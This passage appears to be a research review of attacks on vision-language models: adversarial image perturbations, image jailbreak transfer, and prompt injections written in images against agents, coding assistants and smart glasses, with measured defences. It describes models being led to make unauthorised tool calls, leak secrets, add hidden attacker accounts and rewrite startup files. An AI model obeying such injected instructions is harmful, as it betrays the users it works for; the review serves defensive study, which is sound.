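Mei and colleagues compared how long attacks on LLaVA-1.5 took and how much damage they did. VEAttack took 8.5 hours to alter the full set of COCO test pictures, while the strongest attack on the whole model would have taken an estimated 41.9. The eightfold saving advertised in the paper is for a faster variant that was allowed twice the pixel change. The whole-model attack did more damage, reducing the caption score to 3.1, compared with 7.1 for VEAttack, and the score for questions about text to 0, compared with 10.1.

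The larger advantage of attacking only the encoder is that the attacker needs to know less. An attack on the whole model is designed for a particular task, often using the correct answer, and Mei and colleagues found that images altered to spoil captions did little harm to question answering, and vice versa. VEAttack needs only the encoder's weights and the image. The same altered image spoils both captions and answers, so the attacker does not have to predict what the user will ask.

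### The dispute over transfer

If many models share an encoder, an image crafted to attack that encoder should mislead all of them. The evidence is fairly good. Shayegani and colleagues used the same images on LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, which have different language models but the same version of CLIP, and most attempts succeeded on both. VEAttack images, computed using CLIP, ruined the captions of LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo about equally.

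Transfer to models with a different encoder is a separate matter. Mei and colleagues tested it with changes of up to 16/255 and measured the quality of captions:

| Encoder used to compute the pictures | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| CLIP retrained to resist small changes | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

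The paper describes transfer as strong and gives Qwen-VL as an example, but pictures made on ordinary CLIP lowered Qwen-VL's score by only 5 per cent. Pictures made on the retrained CLIP developed by Schlarmann and colleagues did far more harm. Mei and colleagues explain that a resistant encoder ignores superficial changes, so the attacker has to distort the picture's content more deeply, and these deeper changes also affect other encoders. Zini and colleagues suggest that attackers could use their pictures against any system with the same encoder, but they left testing transfer between models to future work.

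Schaeffer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about jailbreaks. They used more than 40 open models, including 18 they built themselves to vary one component at a time. They optimised images against whole models, sometimes eight at once, to make the models comply with harmful requests. Every image worked on the models it was optimised against, but in the main experiments none worked on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. Rando and colleagues independently reported a similar failure in 2024.

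They then looked for conditions in which transfer might be easier. Among models that started from identical weights and differed only in some additional training data, a picture made on one model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the attacked model. Pictures computed on eight close relatives of a target had nearly the full effect on it, but they had no effect on a model with the same starting components whose projector had gone through a separate first stage of training. The way a model converts encoder vectors into image tokens therefore seems to matter a great deal for this kind of attack.

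Much of the disagreement arises because the studies define success differently. VEAttack succeeds if it makes the encoder's output wrong in any direction, which degrades every model that relies on that output. Schaeffer and colleagues measured success by how much the image increased the share of answers that were both harmful and useful to someone with a harmful purpose. They counted nonsensical answers as failures, although these would be a complete success for VEAttack.

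The definition of success matters even among studies of jailbreaks. Niu and colleagues reported in 2024 that their image jailbreaks transferred to other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the study counted any answer that did not open with a stock refusal as a success, even if it was nonsense, and did not report results for the same models without the attack. When they sent LLaVA one of the study's featured requests without an image, they got nearly the same harmful answer.

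Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation for the failures. All language models read the same words, so a text jailbreak presents each of them with the same input. Image tokens are more like a direct intervention in a model's internal vectors, and each model arranges those vectors in its own way. In their mathematical example, two networks compute the same function, but the internal vectors of one are a random rotation of the other's. A change that works best on the first network then has, on the second, a fraction R of its original effect, with

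average size of R ≈ √(2/(πH)),

where H is the number of entries in each vector. For the 5,120 entries in the larger LLaVA-1.5 this comes to about 1 per cent, and the effect is as likely to go in the wrong direction as in the right one. Real models differ by more than a rotation, as the paper acknowledges. But its measurements point the same way: after the projector, no two of the models compared had similar vectors for the same pictures. When the researchers skipped the encoder and projector and altered the image tokens directly, the attacks did transfer between language models.

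This also suggests why an attack on a shared encoder can succeed where a jailbreak computed through the whole model fails. Every projector trained on CLIP has learned to convert CLIP's vector for an ambulance into input that its own language model treats as an ambulance. If an attack makes CLIP produce that vector for a different picture, the projector converts it in the same way. A jailbreak computed through one complete model can depend on peculiarities of its projector that other models lack. No study has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results of Shayegani and colleagues, whose jailbreak relied on what the picture appeared to show.

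A later result is evidence that image jailbreaks can transfer between models, which Schaeffer and colleagues had not ruled out. They had suspected that images give an attacker so much freedom that the computation finds a solution that works only on the attacked models. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) restricted the kinds of image allowed. They also accepted any answer close in meaning to the target, because they had found that requiring exact words ties an image to one model. They computed a single image on Qwen2-VL and tried it on five other open models. On three sets of harmful requests, average compliance rose from 41 to 71 per cent, from 6 to 52 per cent and from 35 to 59 per cent. On three commercial models, it rose from 20 to 32 per cent.

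Part of the rise in compliance comes from wording that the attack adds to the request. On the set where compliance had risen from 6 to 52 per cent, Cui and colleagues tested the added wording without the picture on four of the five models. Compliance was about 25 per cent with the wording alone and 58 per cent with the picture included. On one of the four, a newer LLaVA, the wording alone produced 91 per cent compliance and the picture added almost nothing. The gain from the picture is still real transfer of a jailbreak, but the experiment did not test whether an exact sentence chosen by the attacker would transfer.

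## Instructions written in images, tested on commercial models

An attacker can also write an instruction in an image in ordinary letters. The image encoder works as intended when it passes this text on to the language model. The weakness is in the language model, which may follow the instruction instead of treating it as part of the document the user asked about. Retraining the encoder to ignore text is not a solution, because it would then be useless for invoices, forms and screenshots. The attack doesn't require access to the model's weights or gradients, so researchers can test it directly on commercial models. The altered images described so far mostly failed to control those models.

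### From false labels to orders

Text in images first caused trouble by misleading models about what the images showed. Goh (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, described units inside CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One of them reacts to a picture of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. As a result, The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports, CLIP mistook an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" for an iPod. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Multimodal neurons*, called this a typographic attack and noted that anyone with pen and paper could carry it out.

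*QuISE* (2026) distinguishes such false evidence from text that a model takes as an instruction. In 2023 Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that LLaVA and PandaGPT ignored instructions written on pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, followed them. According to DailyAI, an early user, Riley Goodside, posted a picture on 14 October 2023 that looked blank to people but contained off-white text on a white background. The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* reported that the model followed the text and announced a sale at a cosmetics chain. Johann Rehberger, a security specialist at the games company Electronic Arts, used text in an image to make the model send a summary of the conversation to an outside server.

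Later tests measured how often such text works, but several made the attack easy. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, wrote instructions on photographs and tried to make GPT-4-turbo output a fixed string instead of a description. Twelve wordings succeeded in 73 to 100 per cent of attempts when the text was conspicuous, and the most successful method of making it hard to see worked in 64 per cent. However, the researchers sent the picture without a user request, so the text was the model's only instruction. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), the user's message told the model to follow the picture, and the commercial models ran with their guardrails switched off.

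In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) studied why some images containing written instructions succeed as attacks and others fail. They varied the size and appearance of the text and tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude. Attacks succeeded more often when the image's vector was closer to the vector for the same words as typed text, with correlations between distance and success ranging from −0.71 to −0.93. An encoder that represents written text more faithfully therefore also helps attackers, unless the language model does not follow the injected instructions.

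### Agents that work from the screen

Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) used *VPI-Bench* to test agents, which operate software for a user and can do harm before anyone reads an answer. They rebuilt parts of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client, and placed malicious instructions in pop-ups, messages and emails. A person would have noticed most of these instructions, but the researchers assumed that the user had handed over the task and was not watching. In one of the 306 cases, the user wants the cheapest glasses, and a pop-up tells the agent to fill in a form with bank details from the user's files.

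The table shows how often four of the eight agents completed the malicious task, in per cent. A majority vote of three language models determined whether an agent had completed the task, and this matched human judgement in 95 per cent of cases.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, whole computer | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, whole computer | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
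| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser only | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |

The agents that controlled the whole computer worked from screenshots. The browser agents could also read the page's code, which contained the injected instructions as plain text, so their rates of up to 100 per cent do not measure how readily a model obeys text in an image. Comparing the two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.7 does not isolate the effect of the image either, because the version that controlled the computer had additional defences from its developer, Anthropic, and faced different malicious tasks.

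A warning in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, lowered the rates for some combinations of agent and site and raised them for others. The user's request mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 97 per cent of cases when it had to reply to emails, but in 17 per cent when it only had to summarise them. Replying already involves sending messages, so an injected instruction to send another seems less out of place. A test with no user request, or with one that suits the attacker, can therefore greatly overstate the danger.

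### Four conditions for a realistic test

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, and Meta, set four conditions that a realistic test should meet:

- the user makes a specific, ordinary request about the image, and the attacker's text has to compete with it;
- the attacker controls only the image;
- the attacker wants one particular harmful outcome, so a confused or merely worse answer does not count;
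- the attacker has only black-box access to the model.

They judged that Bailey and colleagues' attack met the first three conditions but needed access to the model's weights, and that Nagaraja and colleagues' test did not include the user's request.

The researchers used 100 document images from DocVQA, a public collection of questions about documents, and kept the original question as the user's request. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to call a particular tool, such as a function that pays a bill. The developer's instructions allowed the call only if the user's request explicitly required it, which it never did. An attempt succeeded only if the model issued a working call with the exact name and arguments, not if it described the call or wrote it out as program code. In the other test, the developer's instructions contained a fictional user's personal details and told the model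 not to reveal them. An attempt succeeded if the answer contained the detail the attacker wanted.

Images altered with gradients computed on other models almost always failed. Chen and colleagues tried three such methods, including one that could change the pixels without limit, and the success rates ranged from 0 to 10 per cent. They suggest that the attacks fail because language models have so many possible outputs. A classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^150 different texts of 30 tokens, and a tool call usually has to match one of very few of them. These results do not contradict the 66 per cent success rate that Yang and colleagues reported on models they had no access to, because Chen and colleagues did not test that attack.

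Plainly written instructions in the style of *VPI-Bench* succeeded somewhat more often, at most 18 per cent of the time on the commercial models. The researchers then tuned the written text by repeatedly querying the target model. The table compares the two approaches' success rates in per cent. The first three models are commercial and the others are open.

| Model | Tool call, plain instruction | Tool call, tuned text | Private detail, tuned text |
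|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 47 | 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 47 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 85 | 99 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1 | 85 | 82 |

The tuning mattered most on the most resistant models. Without it, the researchers' best texts triggered the tool call in 75 per cent of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 6 per cent on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so a tester who tried only fixed texts would have judged those two models nearly safe.

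The rates for private details are higher partly because the criterion is looser, since a leaked detail counts in any phrasing. They also somewhat overstate the practical danger. The model writes its answer to the user, so an attacker gains from the leak only if they can read that answer, for example in a shared chat channel. An unauthorised tool call does harm no matter who reads the answer, although the attacker has to know which tools the agent has.

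An attacker may not know which model the victim uses or what the victim will ask. To test attacks on an unknown model, Chen and colleagues took images tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 and showed them to the other two commercial models. GPT-5.5 made the tool call in 20 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39 per cent. To test an unknown question, they moved the tuned text to a different document with a different question. The rate fell from 47 to 30 per cent on GPT-5.5 and from 85 to 56 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tuned text transfers much better than the altered pixels did, perhaps because every model reads the same words.

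### A message and an image sent to an assistant

The same researchers attacked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer and can join conversations on the chat service Discord. They simulated a Discord channel in which the attacker was an ordinary member who could send the assistant a message and an image. OpenClaw's system prompt forbids the model to follow instructions in outside material, and the software surrounds each untrusted message with further warnings.

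The attacker wanted the assistant to overwrite one of the files it reads at every start. The new file would permit something previously forbidden, such as running commands from a certain website, and would stay in effect until someone noticed. The assistant also had to make the change without writing anything in the channel. A text message alone, which the researchers tuned at length, never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked in 32 per cent of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A message with a tuned image worked in 90 per cent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 100 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

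Chen and colleagues then sent one of these images, with one message, to a real OpenClaw assistant that used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The assistant downloaded and ran a malicious script. This attack does not meet their second condition, because the attacker also wrote a message. They did not test the image without a message, so the image's separate contribution is unknown, but it made possible attacks that tuned text could not achieve.

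### Cost, position and newer models

Each attempt in the document tests could use up to 1,600 queries to the target model. Attempts that succeeded in triggering a tool call took a median of roughly 540 queries on Claude Opus 4.7, 380 on GPT-5.5 and about 30 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone targeting one company's assistant could probably make that many queries, although a provider might notice hundreds of nearly identical documents from one account. An attacker can instead tune the attack on a different model and transfer it to the target, but this succeeds less often.

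Where the image appears in the conversation may matter more. A model receives each part of a conversation with a label for its origin, such as the user or a tool, and developers train models to give material from tools less authority. Chen and colleagues placed the image in the user's turn, as happens when a person uploads a document. Agents often receive images, such as screenshots, from tools. The researchers expect their attack to work less well when the image comes from a tool, but they did not test this.

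Newer models have replaced all three commercial models in the study. *Conartist* (2026) tests multi-step injections on models including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It covers both agents that exchange text with tools and agents that work from the screen, so it addresses a broader question than whether a model follows instructions written in an image.

### Simple defences

Chen and colleagues tested seven lightweight defences against the images they had tuned on the undefended models. Two were warnings in the system prompt, one to treat all text in images as data and the other to call tools only when the user asked for this. Two more blurred the writing, either by strong JPEG compression or by halving the image's resolution and enlarging it again.

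The remaining three used a second, smaller model to transcribe the text in the picture, and gave the main model both the transcript and the picture. In one version, the second model left out anything that looked like an injection. In another, the main model also received a warning to ignore instructions that appeared only in the picture. The last version left the transcript complete but placed a warning before and after it. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model still made the unauthorised tool call.

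| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Warning that text in images is data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Warning about tool calls | 46 | 8 | 18 |
| JPEG compression | 21 | 24 | 65 |
| Lower resolution, then enlargement | 4 | 25 | 57 |
| Filtered transcript | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| Filtered transcript and warning | 32 | 3 | 16 |
| Complete transcript between warnings | 21 | 6 | 5 |

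No defence brought the attack success rate near zero on all three models. The warning about tool calls worked well on Claude Opus 4.7 but hardly at all on GPT-5.5, and the reverse was true of changing the resolution. Filtering the transcript could not remove the injection altogether, because the main model still received the original image.

Even these figures probably overstate how well the defences work. The researchers had tuned each text for one model, one document and one question, so any change to the conditions was likely to spoil some of the attacks. With no defence at all, moving the text to another document reduced the rate on GPT-5.5 to 30 per cent, which is lower than the rate with either warning or with the filtered transcript. The researchers also did not tune the texts against any defence. The study does not report whether the models still answered the users' questions correctly.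 All seven defences work from outside the model, whereas another defence, ARGUS, alters the model's hidden states as it runs to steer which instructions it follows.

### Attackers who know the defence

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against an attacker who knew how each one worked and had up to ten attempts per page to get past it. The attacker's pop-ups looked like everyday notices, such as a security check or a sign-in request. The harmful part was the button's destination, which appeared only in the page's code. Agents that saw only the screenshot could not tell where the button led, and many people would presumably click it too, so the attack is closer to phishing than to an explicit order.

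The adapted attacks succeeded in an average of 91.87 per cent of runs against ten defences for agents that work from screenshots, and 91.99 per cent against eleven defences for agents that also use the page's code. Adaptation alone does not explain these high averages, because most of the defences had already failed against fixed pop-ups. The fixed pop-ups succeeded against undefended agents in about 90 per cent of runs, and several detectors never raised an alarm.

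Adapting the pop-ups made the most difference against defences that had worked on fixed ones. With SnapGuard, which searches screenshots for signs of an injection, the attack success rate on the screenshot agent rose from 24 per cent for fixed pop-ups to 78 per cent for adapted ones. The rate rose from 37 to 70 per cent with a method that shows the agent examples of cautious behaviour, and from 61 to 88 per cent with DeAction, which checks each proposed action against the user's request.

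Some of these defences had looked much stronger in earlier tests. When the same researchers used the explicit pop-ups from *VPI-Bench*, four defences stopped every attack on the agent that also reads the page's code. The researchers then retrained one of the four, a detector called WARD, on the new pop-ups. It stopped all the fixed attacks but raised false alarms on 39 per cent of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77 per cent for the other. They do not report any attack adapted to the retrained detector.

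All these agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Successful pages also worked on two other open models, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, in 84 to 95 per cent of runs on average, but the study did not test the large commercial models that Chen and colleagues attacked.

### The same words as text and as an image

The low success rates of plain instructions in Chen and colleagues' tests suggest that models are less likely to follow written instructions when they are in an image. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Render Before Reading*. They gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one as an image, such as to answer in French and to answer in German. When given only one instruction, the models almost always followed it in either form. When the two conflicted, the models followed the text between twice as often (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 300 times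 as often (Kimi-K2.6) as the image.

The researchers used this difference to build a defence called Pictionary. Software converts untrusted text, such as an email or a web page, into an image before the model receives it. The user's request and the developer's instructions remain text. The model can still read the email, but is less likely to follow instructions in it. With seven fixed attacks, the attacks' success rate on GPT-5.4 mini fell from 75 per cent to zero when the injection was in a document from the user. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it fell only from 98 to 55 per cent.

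They also tested the defence against stronger attackers: two automated search methods and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on it. All of them could tune their attacks for the image version. The injections were in material that banking tools returned to the agent, and the researchers counted a case as lost if any attack they had collected succeeded. The table gives the percentage of cases lost.

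| Model | Injection as text | Injection as image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |

The benefit varied greatly. The human experts' results show the same drop for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, one case out of 42. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained almost nothing. The text figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from a set-up in which the system prompt told the model to act without asking for clarification. No attack succeeded in the reported trials with the default prompt.

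These images reached the models as tool results, the position that Chen and colleagues did not test. The rates were 17 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 12 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, well below the 47 per cent that both models showed with images in the user's turn. This fits the expectation that models give tool results less authority, but the tasks and attacks differed too much for the comparison to show whether they do.

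With this defence, models sometimes misread long numbers and program code in the pictures. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly copied 93 per cent of items such as account numbers and web addresses from images, compared with all of them from text. On a test of repairing software, its success rate fell from 66 to 57 per cent and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 66 to 56 per cent, while Kimi-K2.6's did not fall. Costs rose by between about a quarter and a half. Speech gave similar protection in a small trial, where converting the untrusted text into a recording cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-Audio Mini from 27 to 1 per cent.

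The result seems to conflict with earlier findings that models comply with harmful requests more readily when the request is in an image. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues point out that refusing harmful content and following instructions are separate behaviours, and that both can be weaker for images. Using an image can therefore make a jailbreak easier but a prompt injection harder. Chen and colleagues' agent test also fits this account, because the attacker added an image to a text message and did not have to choose between them.

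Zhang, Baroian and colleagues trace the difference to training, in which models learn to follow instructions mostly from text. They compared four open models before and after this training. In Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the success rate of injections from 2 to 69 per cent in text, but only from 0 to 5 per cent in images. When they trained three other open models on harmless instructions written as images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. They did not train matching models on the same instructions as text, so part of the increase may come from better instruction-following in general.

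Pictionary offers no protection when the untrusted material is already an image, such as a screenshot or a scanned form. Training agents to act on what appears on a screen may also weaken the difference that Pictionary depends on.

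## Image attacks shown on products and wearable devices

In a product, the software around the model controls how uploaded pictures are resized, which files an agent may open and which actions need the user's approval. Security researchers have demonstrated several attacks in which this software passed the model text that the user never saw. Most accounts of these attacks describe a few successful examples without giving success rates. A study of smart glasses does give rates for a related attack, in which an attacker leaves instructions printed on paper where the wearer will pass.

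### Pictures that change when a product shrinks them

Many products shrink large pictures before sending them to the model, to save computation. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but contain a legible instruction once shrunk.

Reducing a picture from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,000 by 750 means turning 12 million pixels into 750,000. One common method computes each new pixel from 16 neighbouring pixels in the original, giving some more weight than others. Details that hardly affect how the large picture looks can therefore determine how the small one looks, and in this attack they produce a false pattern that forms letters. Fine stripes on a shirt can produce broad false bands on television for a similar reason, because the camera takes too few samples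 to record the stripes accurately.

Like other attacks that use written instructions, this one doesn't require the model's weights, but the attacker must match the picture to the product's resizing method. The common methods need different pictures, and software libraries implement each method slightly differently. The researchers worked out from the outside which method each product used. They also released a free tool that makes such pictures, so later attackers need less skill.

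Their most serious demonstration connected Gemini CLI, Google's command-line program for using Gemini models, to Zapier, a service that lets a model operate other applications. When the user uploaded the picture, Gemini followed the hidden instruction and used Zapier to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The program displayed no preview, and it did not ask for permission because the default configuration for the Zapier connection approved every tool call automatically. A user who had to approve each call could have stopped the email.

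Trail of Bits also made hidden instructions appear in Vertex AI Studio (Google's platform for developers), Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture but gave the model the reduced one, so even a careful user would not have seen what the model received. Trail of Bits gives no success rates for these products and does not report a reply from Google.

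Besides resizing images, software makes other changes to files before a model receives them. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, extended the work on resizing to these other changes, including audio conversion.

### Two findings about coding assistants

In July 2026 the press reported that instructions hidden in images had misled AI coding assistants. The reports covered two findings, InkJect and Ghostcommit, by different teams.

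*Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports on InkJect, the first of these attacks. The AI security company DeepKeep placed instructions in images in a public code repository, a shared online folder for a software project. When a developer asked a model to build something using that repository, the model opened one of the images as part of the work. In one test, the developer asked for a simple information page on a website, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker, without mentioning it.

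DeepKeep names four models that followed such instructions: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2. Some images used white text on a white background. In others, the company distorted the lettering so that character-recognition software could not read it but the models could. DeepKeep informed both developers, but Davison reports no reply from either. The article says that success varied between models but gives no figures, so it does not show how often the website test worked.

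DeepKeep's technical chief says that models which would refuse an attack in text carried it out when the instruction was in an image. In the tests behind Pictionary, however, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues found that models followed text more readily than images. These findings can both be true because the tests compared identical, harmless instructions, whereas DeepKeep is concerned with guardrails that recognise attacks in text. An image can influence the model less than text does and still work better for an attacker if the guardrails would detect the text version.

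Sood (2026), in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG*, and other reports from the same week describe the second finding, Ghostcommit. (PNG is a common image format.) Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed the attack on 11 July, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. The attacker's goal is to steal passwords and access keys, which developers often keep in a file inside the project.

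The attacker begins with a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. It includes an image containing the instructions and a text file that presents the image as part of the project's coding conventions. If the maintainers accept it, nothing happens until a developer asks a coding agent for an ordinary piece of work. The agent then reads the conventions, opens the image and copies the secrets into the new code, encoded so that scanning software does not recognise them. Once the developer publishes the code, the attacker can read the secrets.

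InkJect relies on a developer pointing the model to someone else's repository. In Ghostcommit, the image is already part of the developer's own project, where an agent has more reason to trust it.

Chattopadhyay and Ediga also examined 6,480 pull requests from the previous 90 days in 300 of the most active public repositories, to see how likely such a proposal is to be accepted. Of those that maintainers accepted, 73 per cent had received no substantive review from a person or a program. The figure may overstate the attacker's chances, since maintainers presumably look harder at a stranger's proposal than at a colleague's. However, the automated reviewers that might catch a malicious proposal, such as Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, do not examine images by default.

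### The same model in different tools

The outcome of the Ghostcommit attack depended on the coding tool, which supplies the model with its standing instructions and files and carries out its actions. The researchers ran the same version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in three tools. *Shattering the 99% Security Illusion* (2026) reports that the model copied the secrets into the code in ten out of ten runs in Cursor and Antigravity, and in none out of ten in Anthropic's own Claude Code, where it refused. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) adds that Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried.

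Ten runs are enough to show that the tools differ, but not that Claude Code is safe. A tool that obeyed the attack a quarter of the time would still refuse it in all ten runs about one time in 18. The runs also repeated a single attack, and another image might have produced a different result.

In the NSFOCUS experiment, the tool evidently affected whether the model objected, but this does not establish NSFOCUS's conclusion that the tool's design matters more than the model's training. In Claude Code, the model itself declined and explained that leaking secrets was inappropriate, so its training may have contributed to the refusal. The published accounts do not identify which part of the tool made the difference, which other developers would need to know to copy it.

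The researchers also built an automated reviewer that does look at images. Rankiteo's *'Ghostcommit' hides prompt injection in images to fool AI agents, steal secrets* reports that the reviewer blocked 79 of 80 variants of the attack and raised no false alarms on 30 legitimate pull requests. Thirty requests are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 20, because a reviewer with that rate would still have about a one-in-five chance of approving all 30. An attacker could also tune an image against the reviewer, much as Chen and colleagues tuned written text against commercial models.

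The researchers informed the makers of the affected tools. Malwarebytes, NSFOCUS and Rankiteo quote no reply from them.

### Printed instructions and smart glasses

Smart glasses with a camera send the model pictures of whatever is in front of the wearer. An attacker can therefore put an instruction on a wall or a sign without having any contact with the device or its owner. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, studied six kinds of harm. Three affect decisions:

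- the model refuses to describe the scene;
- it sends the wearer in the wrong direction when asked for the exit;
- it describes a path with stairs as flat.

The other attacks produce answers with an offensive word, a hostile description of a person, or a one-sided summary of a public notice. The false answers about exits and stairs would be most dangerous to visually impaired people, who use such devices for guidance and may be unable to check the answers.

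The attacker does not know what the wearer will ask but can guess from the location, since people near stairs tend to ask whether the way is safe. Li and colleagues express this as a search for the text and placement that succeed most often over likely questions:

π* = the π that maximises the average of A(f(q, g(x; π))) over questions q from Q.

Here π is a choice of wording and placement, g adds it to the scene x, and f is the model's answer to the question q. A equals 1 if the answer meets the attacker's goal and 0 otherwise, and Q is the set of plausible questions for that kind of place. The average is the success rate the attacker can expect when strangers ask the questions.

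The researchers first tested candidate texts of up to 15 words by adding them below 600 ordinary photographs, 100 for each harm. They used 12 models, including GPT-4o, two Gemini, two Claude and two Llama models and four versions of Qwen. Texts that closely fitted the scene worked better. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 helped write the candidates and also judged whether each attack had succeeded. For the exit question, an attack counted only if the model gave the wrong direction without saying that its answer came from the written text. This criterion is sensible because a wearer who hears about an odd sign has some warning.

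They then printed the texts, placed them in real rooms and took more than 200 photographs through Meta smart glasses. The same 12 models answered questions about these photographs. The study tests the models on images from the glasses' camera, but does not test the complete assistant that Meta sells with the glasses.

The table shows the average of the published results for the 12 models and the highest rate for any single model. The last column shows the average after the first of two defences, which masks suspicious text. All figures are percentages of attempts.

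| Attacker's goal | Average | Highest | Average with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description of the scene | 34 | 100 | 4 |
| Wrong direction to the exit | 37 | 100 | 3 |
| Stairs described as flat | 49 | 100 | 8 |
| Hostile description of a person | 25 | 92 | 3 |
| One-sided summary of a notice | 12 | 31 | 2 |
| Offensive word | 7 | 35 | 0 |

Nearly all the published rates are multiples of one twenty-sixth, which suggests that each model answered about 26 photographs for each goal, so comparisons between individual models are rough. The abstract gives 60 per cent as the top rate in real settings, but the detailed results include five rates of 100 per cent. The researchers took these photographs in good light from no more than two metres away, conditions they had found favourable to the attack.

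The averages hide large differences between models, and a model that resists the attack on one task may fail on another. Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest of the open Qwen models in the study, followed the attacker's text every time on all three decision tasks. Neither Claude model ever gave the wrong exit, but the Sonnet version described stairs as safe in 62 per cent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 88 per cent of cases. The newer Gemini 3 Flash never did, but it was more easily misled about exits.

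Larger models were often more vulnerable. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the wrong exit in 4 per cent of cases, and the 72-billion-parameter version did so in 77 per cent. Li and colleagues infer that stronger reasoning does not protect a model. The smaller model may have been misled less often because it read the text less well or could not apply it to the question. If so, the attack will become easier as models get better at reading, until developers teach them which text to disregard.

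Distance affected the success rate more than any other physical condition the researchers varied. On Qwen3-VL-235B the rate fell from 67 per cent at one metre to 29 per cent at two and a half metres, and on GPT-4o it fell from 26 per cent to zero. Poor light and an oblique view reduced success only moderately. The researchers also report that text worked better near the top of the scene, but that comparison seems to use only about 14 photographs per position, and the pattern was not consistent on the most vulnerable model.

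Most of the printed instructions were conspicuous, so a sighted wearer could have read them and grown suspicious. The models could also read Chinese and German texts, which the researchers tried for places where the wearer would not know the language, and fluorescent ink that appears only under ultraviolet light. The researchers ran the study in fairly controlled indoor settings, where text stays in view longer than it might on a busy street.

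### Masking text and pulling image tokens back

The masking defence, TaCo-Guard, works on the photograph before the encoder receives it. Character-recognition software finds each piece of text. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. The defence blurs only the regions that score above 0.7, so the wearer can still ask about an ordinary sign. The defence needs no access to the model that answers the question, which makes it suitable for commercial services.

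Masking reduced the average success rate over all models and goals from 27 to 3 per cent, but the attacks were designed for undefended models. An attacker who knew about TaCo-Guard could look for lettering that the recognition software misses, and DeepKeep's distorted text suggests that such lettering exists. The attacker could also put up a false sign that contains no instruction, such as one stating that the exit is on the left. A classifier would be unlikely to flag it, but it would mislead the model and perhaps the wearer. Li and colleagues describe both defences as prototypes that need testing against more varied attacks.

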